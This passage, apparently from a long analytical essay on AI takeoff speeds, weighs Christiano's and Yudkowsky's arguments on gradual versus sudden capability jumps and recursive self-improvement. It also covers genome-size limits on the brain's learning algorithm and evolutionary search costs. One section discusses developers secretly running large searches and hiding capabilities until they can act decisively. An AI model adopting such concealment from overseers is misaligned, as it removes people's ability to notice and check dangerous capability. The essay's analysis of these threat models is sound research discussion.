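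The same gain looks smaller compared with total progress, which includes the fivefold yearly growth in computation. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the total is fifteenfold a year.

| How the gain is divided | Largest single gain | Worth at 3-fold a year | Worth at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal innovations | 1.41-fold | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 20 random shares, on average | 3.5-fold | 14 months | 5½ months |
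| One innovation dominates | 100-fold | 4 years 2 months | 20 months |

By the last column, even the 100-fold innovation amounts to somewhat less than several years of progress, though it would still shock the companies that didn't have it.

### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano made a more general case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky later answered it passage by passage in a chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In the "slow" takeoff Christiano predicts, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, well above the 3% the essay treats as normal.

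Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world almost as much. Investors have a strong reason to fund these intermediate systems. If it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could "merely radically transform" it, because the investors would have enjoyed six months of absurd profits. Christiano also thinks that technologies have rarely depended on a single secret ingredient, and that AI applications in particular have owed relatively little to key insights.

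Christiano argues that selection steadily improves the trait it selects for, while side effects can change abruptly. He was responding to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Byrnes also cites and which looks like a counterexample to gradual progress because only humans build power stations. Evolution selected for reproduction, and the ability to do science was a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly.

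He applied the same reasoning to generality, the ability to learn more or less anything. If generality is very valuable, developers will give up speed or pay higher costs to get it early. The first general systems should then be weak, with a long way to go before they match people. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He thought it very plausible that machines will become general while still less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but he didn't think it followed that they would take years to do anything dangerous.

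Christiano's argument doesn't require costly priors, since investors would also want a rough version of a short algorithm. But the rough version has to do something valuable, and there should be many that do if efficiency comes from thousands of separate details.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system will have precursors, but denied that they will have proportionate effects. An AI built on 19 of 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the final system's intelligence, and even with 95% of the intelligence it might have hardly any of the impact. AlphaGo added few new ideas to earlier AI technology, but it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these did not simply fly 80% slower than the final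 plane.

Yudkowsky also thought that Christiano had explained away the evidence from chimpanzees too easily. Evolution added fairly few genes to an ape that was good at what apes do, and the result was a species that could master farming, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Whatever evolution was selecting for, some small changes to a mind can therefore greatly increase what it can learn. Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently, but Yudkowsky complained that he then treated smooth progress as the default without showing why it should be.

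Self-improvement was another possible source of a jump. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky responded by comparing self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and their number is multiplied by 0.999 in each generation, practically none are left after 10,000 generations, but if it is multiplied by 1.001, there are about 22 million. A tiny improvement in an AI might make a similarly enormous difference if each version designs the next.

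A pile does give some warning, however. With a steady supply of stray neutrons, a multiplication factor of 0.9 produces ten neutrons for each one supplied, 0.99 produces a hundred, and 0.999 produces a thousand. Physicists can see the threshold coming if they count neutrons, but not if they wait for the pile to produce useful power. AI developers would get a similar warning if they measured how much their systems contributed to the next version. Yudkowsky's objection would then be that the warning might be short. The last almost-critical pile existed only an hour before the first critical one, and he thought mediocre self-improvement might come a month or an hour before the great kind.

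His remarks about regulation are a more direct problem for the claim that organisations will put partial results to work. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if most of the delay comes from approval. AI that can build houses is subject to the same laws that already stop people from building them. So many useful partial results could change the economy very little until some system was powerful enough to get round the obstacles. This is a good reason not to rely on economic growth as a warning sign, but a weaker reason to expect a jump in capability, because a system can be easy to test and impressive to use even if the law keeps it out of hospitals.

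Yudkowsky chose his examples because they show that a missing part can make nearly all the difference, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. LLMs have developed more as Christiano expected. Companies have sold one version after another and used the prospect of better ones to fund larger data centres. This makes Christiano's account of investment more believable, though it can't show whether a different algorithm would have early versions that companies could sell.

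### When an expensive search ends in a jump

An expensive search can produce its whole benefit at once. A drug company, for example, can spend years testing compounds that do nothing and then find one that cures the disease. Similarly, an AI company might spend several hundred million dollars testing ten million designs at 10²⁰ FLOP each, for a total of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the best design found so far keeps getting better, the company can sell or publish improvements throughout the search. But if only one design is better than existing methods, the company gets its whole return from a single test.

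A search with no partial successes can't find a complicated design. Ten million blind guesses are about enough to find one particular combination of 23 yes-or-no choices. Every further choice doubles the number of guesses needed, so a design with hundreds of independent details is far out of reach unless designs with more of the details right score higher. If the efficient learner depends on that many details, the search that found it must have used intermediate scores. This is the best argument for connecting costly priors with gradual progress, and it applies to both evolution and engineers.

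Still, those scores may not matter to anyone outside the search. A program might improve steadily at a set of small learning puzzles but become commercially useful only near the end of the search. And 23 choices are enough to make one very important change to an otherwise complete design, so a long, gradual search can still end with a large step.

Impatient investors make the drug-company pattern less likely. A team that has spent $500 million without any sign of progress will have trouble raising another $500 million. But a company with a profitable LLM business could pay for the search from its own income, and would have to justify the spending to fewer people.

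Such a company could also keep the search quiet. Outsiders can see a data centre but not which programs it runs, and a company that already trains LLMs could set aside some of its chips without building anything new. It could then use the partial results internally. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that developers might not release an early version because they have safety or ethical concerns, want time to study it, or have better work for their engineers than preparing a product that will soon be out of date. Byrnes also expects little pressure to earn money because his algorithm would be cheap to train, but that wouldn't apply to a company paying for a giant search. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky adds that operators may hide a capability if showing it would attract unwelcome attention before they could do anything decisive with it.

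A company that keeps a valuable system secret for six months, however, gives up the profits Christiano describes, which it could have spent on more chips, and risks a rival releasing something similar first. It could more easily justify keeping one last improvement secret than six years of improvements.

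## How much can the genome specify?

Anything a brain contains before experience has to come from a fertilised egg, and most of the instructions in an egg are DNA. The length of the human genome therefore limits how much detail evolution can have built in. Byrnes cites this limit as one reason to think the brain's learning algorithm is simple. The limit is very tight if the genome has to list the brain's connections, but generous if it only has to hold rules for making them.

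### From base pairs to megabytes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so a full copy needs 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes (MB). Much of it seems to do nothing. Geneticists can estimate the useful share by looking for sequence that natural selection has kept from changing, which gives roughly 8%, or 62 MB. That 62 MB covers the liver, the bones and the immune system as well as the brain. Looser definitions of "useful" give a larger figure, up to a maximum of 775 MB.

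A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives an estimate of 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand synapses (connections) each, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses altogether. Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. Listing the target of every synapse, without the strength of each connection, would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes (TB). That is 600,000 times the size of the whole genome and more than seven million times the size of its useful part.

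The list could be shortened, because neurons often connect to their neighbours and naming a neighbour takes fewer bits. But even at one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* treats as implausibly low, the list would take up 12.5 TB, or 16,000 times the size of the whole genome.

A small animal's genome can have room for a full wiring diagram of its nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold 200 million bits, enough to store the table about 2,000 times, and worms of the same inbred strain do have nearly identical wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, which is far too short to list every connection in a human brain, so it must hold rules for building the brain instead.

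Rules can be much shorter than the wiring they produce. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. For a more complex example, suppose there are 3,000 types of neuron, and the genome gives the probability that a cell of one type will connect to a nearby cell of another. A table of these probabilities has nine million entries and, at one byte each, takes up 9 MB, which would fit easily in the useful part of the genome. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass tried a rule of this kind. They used an evolutionary search to adjust the connection probabilities between cell types, and got simulated networks that could control movement without having learned to.

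### The difference from a chimpanzee

Chimpanzees share most of our DNA, so perhaps only a small part of the genome accounts for what is special about human thought. Michael Nielsen estimates the size of that part in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He starts with the roughly 125 million base pairs at which the two species differ, which come to 250 million bits at two bits each. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of these bits concern the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 MB. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is as much information as 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen suggests that no single person could understand it all, but that a group of specialists perhaps could.

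Nielsen's starting figure now looks too low. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) compared near-complete genomes from six ape species, including long repetitive stretches that earlier projects left out. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to line up with another or didn't match it one to one. Applying those percentages to 3.1 billion base pairs, and keeping Nielsen's other assumptions, gives 48 to 106 MB instead of 16. This is only a rough guide, since the range covers several species and chimpanzees are more closely related to us than gorillas or orangutans are.

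More differing letters don't necessarily mean more design. Many of the newly readable differences are in repetitive regions such as centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that cells pull on when they divide. If evolution copies a stretch of 100,000 letters to a new place, Nielsen's method counts 200,000 bits. But an instruction to copy the stretch needs only about 80 bits: 32 for where it starts, 17 for its length and 32 for where the copy goes. A change with such a short description can still matter a great deal. The genes that Yoo and colleagues identified as unique to humans include *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, which biologists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

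If only 8% of Nielsen's original 125 million base pairs do anything, the brain's half comes to little more than 1 MB. The estimate therefore ranges from about 1 MB to about 100 MB, depending on the assumptions. Nielsen calls his numbers very rough and concedes that the key to intelligence may be something humans and chimpanzees share. Byrnes's algorithm is probably shared, since he thinks it runs in the cortex, which other mammals also have. The relevant limit for him is therefore the 62 MB, not the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

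### Zador's bottleneck

Zador called the mismatch between a small genome and the brain's enormous wiring diagram the "genomic bottleneck". He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. He did not conclude from the mismatch that the brain runs a clever general algorithm.

Zador draws some of his evidence from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows with very different tunnels, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He also notes that young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems innate, but each rat has to learn the map of its own surroundings. He suggests that children may acquire language in a similar way, with inherited circuits providing a scaffold for learning whatever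 language they hear.

He also gives an evolutionary reason. If one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth and a rival has 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will usually win because more of its young survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes quickly or when learning eventually leads to greater ability.

Zador thinks the bottleneck may even be an advantage, because a genome that can't store every detail has to store rules that work in many situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so evolution could have given humans a longer one. The lungfish is also a reason not to treat genome length as a measure of brain complexity.

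The burrows show that genomes can hold detailed behaviour, but not that inherited structure is why a child needs so few words to learn a language. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning. Structure compressed into the genome would support the costly-prior account only if it made later learning faster.

### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador and three colleagues tested part of the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a much larger one, the "brain". Every neuron in the larger network has a label made of binary digits, a little like the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find the right cells. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and gives the weight of the connection between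 them. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the procedure was:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to predict the large network's weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those predictions.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The researchers then used the small network to generate a large one and tested it without any further training.

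| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% in each case. The method also worked for video games. A network that played *BeamRider* kept nearly all its skill at 492-fold compression and still did very well at about 3,500-fold. A simulated cheetah controlled by a much smaller network, with 6,092 parameters compressed 4.9-fold, ran well from its first attempt.

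These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000 to one, and they partly reflect redundancy in the original networks, since engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss in performance. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks should compress better, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on a network close to the size of a brain.

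The results for new tasks were mixed. A network grown from the digit-reading genome learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, apparently because it had to unlearn the digits first. The photograph genome did much better when the new task was reading house numbers. It cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. This matched the result of copying all of the original weights, even though the genome was 92 times smaller. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. When the researchers transferred only the last two layers, the network learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

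The cheetah experiment gave the best evidence that compression can produce more general skills. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to tumble or slide along on its back. With compressed networks it ran normally, and when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, these networks adapted faster than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn those movements.

But on the original photograph task, the compressed network started at a higher accuracy and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that accuracy by training. The genome gave it a head start by storing some of the answers, but didn't make it a better learner. A child who learns a new board game in an afternoon presumably has more than a head start, since no ancestor's genome contained the rules.

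The experiment also shows that a shorter description can take more training to find. Ordinary training on the digits took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million presentations. The 500 cycles used five million presentations, plus the work of training the small network. The description was 322 times shorter but took more than four times as much training. This would have been harder still for evolution, because an animal can't write what it has learned back into its genes, as step 2 in effect does.

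### Faster learning from a small genome

Newer experiments suggest that a genome can improve learning itself. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolved networks showed no advantage before training but then learned about ten times as fast. This is almost the opposite of what Shuvaev and colleagues found with the photographs. Together, the results show that networks can inherit knowledge and a talent for learning separately.

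A useful prior may need few numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of a network that their digit genome had produced, its accuracy fell to chance, but it then learned much faster than usual. The range of weight sizes therefore helped even without the original arrangement. *Double-Scoring* (2026) describes a method that uses this sort of information. Its artificial genome holds only the settings of the random distributions that supply the starting weights, and an evolutionary search favours settings that make a working network easy to find.

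*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome have an 8.4-fold "competence advantage" over randomly wired ones. The random sample contained only 65 competent networks, and its weights came from a different distribution, so the wiring may not explain the whole difference.

Another result bears on whether a harder task needs a longer genome. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks to determine whether the last few digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Whenever a network had learned one length, they added another copy of the same module to handle the next. With 80 neurons in a module, each link between modules has 6,400 weights, so direct training had to set that many more weights for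 each added module. A small network that generated the links needed almost the same number of parameters however many modules there were. Both methods produced networks that could handle stretches of 40 digits.

The generated links were very similar from one module to the next, so one short rule with few parameters could produce a long series of useful parts. Hamidi and colleagues tried only this task and one other small memory task, and some of their generating networks were slow to get started, so it's unclear how far the result extends. It does show that a brain with many working parts needn't have a long description.

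### What else is in the egg?

Besides its DNA sequence, an egg contains membranes, proteins and RNA from the mother, and chemical marks on the DNA that affect which genes are active. Some biologists think the genome is one of several things an animal inherits, along with the cell, the environment and sometimes a culture. If so, 62 MB could be an underestimate.

Byrnes replies that the genome specifies the cell's machinery, so the machinery adds little information of its own. He also thinks the marks hold far less design information than the DNA, though he is open to correction. Data on DNA methylation, the best-known mark, support this second point. Methylation occurs mostly at about 28 million sites in the human genome, so one bit per site would add 3.5 MB, and the early embryo erases most of these marks.

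The egg's machinery is more likely to be a general-purpose interpreter for DNA than a hidden plan of the cortex. The case is slightly harder because a short computer program can do a great deal if it calls on a large library, and the egg might contain the biological equivalent. But that library would have to hold information about brains, and most of a cell's basic machinery is much the same in animals that hardly have a brain.

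Physics also determines part of how an organism develops. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, discuss the comparison between a genome and a recipe. A cake recipe doesn't explain how heat makes batter rise, and a genome can likewise leave a lot to the way molecules and cells behave. A computer program that ran the genome would have to include the physics. The basic laws are short to write down, so they would add little to the program's length, but simulating every molecule in a growing embryo would take an impractical amount of computation. The genome's size therefore still limits the length of the program, but not the computation needed to run it.

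Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome works like a generative model. They compare it to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild them. After training, the network can produce new pictures of horses from the few numbers in that layer. On this view, the genome is the middle layer. Evolution sets the numbers, and the developing embryo turns them into an animal, building the machinery that reads them as it grows. Each number affects many of the animal's features, and each feature depends on many numbers.

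Mitchell and Cheney agree that the genome is too small to specify every cell, so their proposal doesn't raise the limit on how much it can specify, but it makes Nielsen's group of specialists look less promising. The group could manage thirty Bibles' worth of text if each specialist studied a small section, but it may not be possible to divide the text this way if the information about any one part of the brain is spread across the whole genome. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to get to AGI by reading DNA either.

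He also puts more weight on people's ability to learn rocket engineering than on the size of the genome. An algorithm general enough to learn it would assume little more than that patterns tend to recur, or that things consist of smaller things, so he thinks it can't be very intricate. He considers the uniformity of the cortex even better evidence. Both arguments depend on whether what the brain inherits is general or specific, and we can't determine that from the genome's size.

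### Training code or trained weights?

The genome is more like the code that trains an LLM than like the model's weights. The code specifies the network's structure, how it learns and how to choose its starting weights, and the data then determine the rest. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which fill a terabyte at one byte each, and the code that trained it would be tiny by comparison. The match isn't exact, because a foal's genome also has to build circuits that work almost from birth. To reproduce those, a programmer would have to include some ready-made weights in compressed form, as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

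At 40 characters a line, 62 MB is enough for about 1.5 million lines of code.

| Description | Size |
|---|---|
| Program of a thousand lines | 40 KB |
| Nielsen's estimate of the human–chimpanzee brain difference | 16 MB |
| Useful part of the human genome | 62 MB |
| Whole human genome | 775 MB |
| Trained weights of Kimi K2 | 1 TB |
| Target of every synapse in a human brain | 460 TB |

Critics say the "genome anchor" in Cotra's forecast mixed up these two roles. It assumed that a transformative model would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 775 million. In *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that this makes no sense to him. The genome limits the complexity of the learning algorithm, but he sees no reason why a trained model should have the same number of parameters. An adult brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, though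 it grew from a 775 MB genome.

The anchor is easier to defend if it treats evolution, rather than childhood, as the training. Training then adjusts the genome, and each lifetime is one trial. However, a byte of DNA isn't much like a weight in a neural network, and most of the genome's bytes probably do nothing. Researchers know roughly how much data an ordinary network needs for each weight, but they can't infer from this how many lifetimes evolution needs for each byte of the genome.

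### Short to write down, hard to find

Stein-Perlman adds that we can learn almost nothing about how hard a simple learning algorithm is to find from the fact that it exists. A thousand-line program can be read in a day, but its 40 KB are 320,000 bits, far too many to find by blind guessing even if nine tenths of them are redundant. We therefore can't infer from the genome's length how much search evolution needed to produce its contents, or whether engineers could do the job with less.

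The genome's size also doesn't show how many useful parts it has. The useful 62 MB could hold 6,000 separate tricks for learning at 10 KB each, or a single 10 KB learning algorithm alongside instructions for reflexes, drives and the rest of the body. The compact-algorithm account therefore needs a further argument to get from tens of megabytes down to something a small team could discover. There is plenty of room for the inherited detail that the costly-prior account proposes, but that account needs evidence that the detail is there.

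Nielsen likes the idea of a simple algorithm because he thinks optimism makes for better research, but he doubts that anyone will ever write AI in a thousand lines. He ends with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who remarked after a heated debate on AI in the 1980s that some of the developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". A hundred ideas of 100 KB each would fill 10 MB, less than a sixth of the useful genome, and one of them might still account for most of the gain in capability.

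## How much search did evolution need, and can machines do it more cheaply?

A 64-bit encryption key is only eight bytes long, but guessing it blindly takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ tries on average, or nearly 300 years at a billion guesses a second. If the lock instead scored each bit separately, the guesser could find the same key in at most 64 tests by flipping one bit at a time and keeping the flips that helped.

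Many searches fall in between. Suppose the lock divides the key into blocks and gives a signal only when every bit in a block is right.

| Bits that must be right together | Guesses at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 2,040 |
| 16 | 262,140 |
| 32 | 8.6 billion |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Evolution had partial feedback of this kind. Long before anything like a human brain existed, an animal that learned slightly faster where food was likely to be would tend to leave slightly more offspring. So how much search evolution needed depends more on how many details had to change together before an animal benefited than on the length of the design.

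Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, turns this into a rough formula:

cost = ½ × 2ᴿ × κ × C² / R

*C* is the total number of bits in the design, *R* is the number that have to be found together, and κ (kappa) is the time it takes to test a learner, per bit of its design. The search time nearly doubles with each bit added to *R*, but grows only with the square of *C*. In Raj's example, a learner needs 400 million bits, a complete one takes 25 years to test, and a billion can be tested at once. If 30 bits have to be found together, the search takes 170 million years. With 40 bits, it takes about 130 billion years, or nine times the age of the universe.

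Raj concludes that an AI couldn't quickly build a series of ever more powerful successors, because each would need another slow search. But his formula assumes that the only way to find out whether a change helps is to try it. An engineer who understands why a learning rule fails can skip most of the billion variants that evolution would have to test. Raj's figure of 400 million bits also comes from estimates of how much of the whole genome is useful, and he notes that the smallest program that learns as well as a person could be much larger or smaller.

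Biologists use a simple simulation called the NK model to study how much feedback evolution gets. Peck and Waxman (2025) use it in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* to show the two extremes. A population starts with a random genome and takes on helpful mutations until no single change helps any more. If each DNA letter affects fitness independently, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of the letters. If every letter interacts with every other, a genome of five million letters gets stuck after about 17 improvements. A search that gets stuck that early can't have produced a brain that needed millions of bits of design.

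The second case also casts doubt on the estimate that 62 MB of the human genome is useful, which comes from counting the DNA that selection protects. Once the population is stuck, changing any letter does harm, so a geneticist using this method would count all 10 million bits as useful, even though nearly all of them are still random. Selection may therefore have put considerably less than 62 MB of information into our genome.

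### How fast can selection add information?

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. Suppose 1 in 1,024 copies of a gene is a new variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually replacing all the others. If selection makes that outcome certain, the population gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

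This requires animals without the variant to die early or leave fewer young. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the total number of these deaths doesn't depend on how strong the selection is. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that Kimura noticed this total, known as Haldane's cost, was exactly the information gained. *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) gives the rate of gain, in bits per generation, as 1.44 times the "load", the fitness a population loses while replacing old variants with better ones. With Kimura's estimate of 0.199 for the load, a population gains 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 MB, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

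The physicist Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He argues that if each pair of parents has *N* offspring, a species can't gain more than about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair, that is one bit. Worden counts only information that affects the body or behaviour, and only part of that can go to the brain. If the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations, its design could contain about 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB.

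The limit is much tighter for what makes human brains special. They grew mostly in the last two million years, or about 80,000 generations of 25 years. Even at a full bit per generation, evolution could have added only 10 KB in that time. Michael Nielsen's estimate of 16 MB is far larger because it counts every difference from chimpanzee DNA, including those that spread by chance. Worden concludes that human brains mostly have more of the circuits found in other primates, with very little new design. That would fit the compact-algorithm account. But 10 KB is still as long as 1,250 of the 64-bit keys, so evolution would have needed plenty of partial feedback to find it.

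Another physicist, David MacKay, thought that sexual reproduction allowed much faster progress. In his model, a genome has *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Children get a random mixture of their parents' bits, so on average they are as fit as their parents, but they vary a lot. If only the fitter half survive, the average rises in every generation. A draft of his textbook, MacKay (2002), gives the gain as

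0.62 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*) bits per generation

where *f* is the fraction of bits that are already good. A genome of 10⁸ bits that starts half good would gain about 3,100 bits in the first generation and become perfect in about 25,000. Without sex, the gain is roughly one bit per generation.

Worden calls the model absurd because good genes don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and it falls to zero if any factor is zero. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because MacKay's model depends only on which half of the children are fitter, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by a sum of logarithms, provided that nothing is zero. A worse problem is that a gene can help one animal and harm another, depending on their other genes. MacKay tried a version of this in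 which bits came in pairs and a pair scored only if its two bits differed. Sex was a disadvantage at first because it split up good pairs, but the sexual population later became fitter than the asexual one because it was better at getting rid of harmful mutations.

Simulations have also cast doubt on the strict limits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* is a blog post that argued for them, but according to its addendum, a simulation with sexual reproduction failed to match its result.

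### A bound with numbers in it

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by how much selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution, compared with what chance alone would produce. The gain per generation, averaged over the possible courses of evolution, is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if animals reproduce without sex. *C* measures how unevenly animals reproduce. It would be 1 if half of them had all the young, in equal shares, and it is 0 if fitness doesn't vary at all. (These letters have different meanings from those in Raj's and Worden's formulas.)

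For a population of 10,000 with sexual reproduction and a *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that comes to 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 MB, which is a tenth of the human genome.

| Rule | Bits per generation | Total after a million generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 36 KB |
| Worden's limit, four offspring per pair | 1 | 125 KB |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 | 75 MB |

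Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have gone this fast. Some of the selection was probably strong, which uses up much more variation in fitness for each bit gained, and changing conditions can undo earlier progress. Kimura and Worden got lower limits because their calculations leave out chance. Each unit of *C* yields about one bit when selection is very strong, but can yield up to *N* bits when selection is so weak that it only slightly improves a variant's chances. Thousands of these weak preferences can together change an animal a great deal, even though each one achieves little.

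This is compatible with both accounts of the brain. Even Worden's illustrative 1.25 MB could hold a short learning algorithm and a lot of inherited detail, and the looser limit allows far more. If most of the information came from many variants with weak effects, evolution's search must have involved many small steps. That would be some support for the costly-prior account, although the evidence concerns the whole body as well as the brain, and evolution's steps may not be useful to engineers.

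### The evolution anchor

None of these rates tells an engineer how much computation the search would take. Cotra's "evolution anchor" estimates it by adding up what nervous systems have done since they first evolved. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives the calculation:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The average animal in this estimate is about as complex as a tiny worm. The total computation is 200 trillion times what was used to train Grok 4. If training runs somehow kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that total in a little over twenty years.

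Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), but counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. A very simple simulated neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, so the answer is 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s. With cruder or more detailed neuron models, they got 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, which comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year. Cotra's figure lies inside that range, but the range spans thirteen orders of magnitude, so this is only weak support for her figure.

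Both estimates may far exceed the search engineers would need, because evolution was selecting for reproduction, not intelligence. Most of the worms in Cotra's total weren't our ancestors. Engineers could limit the search to learning systems, choose tasks that reveal how well they learn, and stop a bad trial after a minute instead of waiting for an animal to grow up.

These estimates may also be too low, because they count nervous systems but not the world around them. An animal's brain affected evolution only through what happened to its body among predators, food and rivals, so anyone repeating the process would have to simulate those too. The same post estimates that doing this atom by atom, with one operation per atom per second, would take 10⁷⁰ operations, but its own inputs give 10⁶⁰. It assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people and a factor of a million for the rest of the environment,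 which makes 10⁴⁴ atoms, simulated for 10¹⁶ seconds. The corrected figure is still 10¹⁹ times Cotra's total.

Nobody would need to simulate every atom. A flight simulator can train a pilot without modelling individual air molecules, and a video of a river already contains the effects of real water. But a learner that has to push things, hide from a rival or ask a question needs a world that responds, which a recording can't do, and simulating a realistic one might take more computation than the learner's brain. The anchor is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound. It also depends on the assumption that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, which we can't infer from our existence alone.

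### Was evolution's search crude?

People who expect machines to need much less search than evolution did often describe evolution as stupid. It has no foresight, it usually can't transfer a useful trait between unrelated species, and it takes a generation to test a change. Engineers are less limited in all three ways. For example, they can read a paper about a method that failed, work out why, and fix it the same afternoon.

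The opposing view is that evolution's search, though slow, was sophisticated and worked in many ways at once. Animals competed with predators, parasites and members of their own species that were also improving, so the tests kept getting harder. Young animals also played together in much more varied ways than an AI does when it plays games against copies of itself. Engineers trying to save computation would want to cut most of this, and might accidentally remove something the search needed.

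There is some evidence that evolution can also get better at searching. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules towards goals that changed from time to time. Each new goal combined the same smaller tasks in a different way. The resulting circuits and molecules adapted quickly to new combinations, because random mutations had become more likely to be useful. Similarly, in MacKay's simulations, a population became fitter faster when the bits in its genomes didn't interact. He took this as a sign that evolution favours genomes whose organisation makes further improvement easier.

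If early trials improved how evolution searched, later useful changes took less computation to find. Dividing all the computation by the number of useful changes would then give a misleading average. Engineers might have to repeat some of that early work if they started from nothing, but they usually have mathematics, programming languages and modular code that they can change one part at a time without breaking the rest. An LLM trained on millions of programs can also suggest changes that are much better than random ones.

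### Byrnes's case for human designers

Byrnes doesn't think engineers will need to repeat evolution's search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that the programmers who write an AI's training code will take evolution's place. People invented every well-known learning algorithm, he says, so they will probably invent the one that leads to AGI. People likewise designed flying machines by studying birds and air rather than by breeding millions of random machines and keeping the ones that flew.

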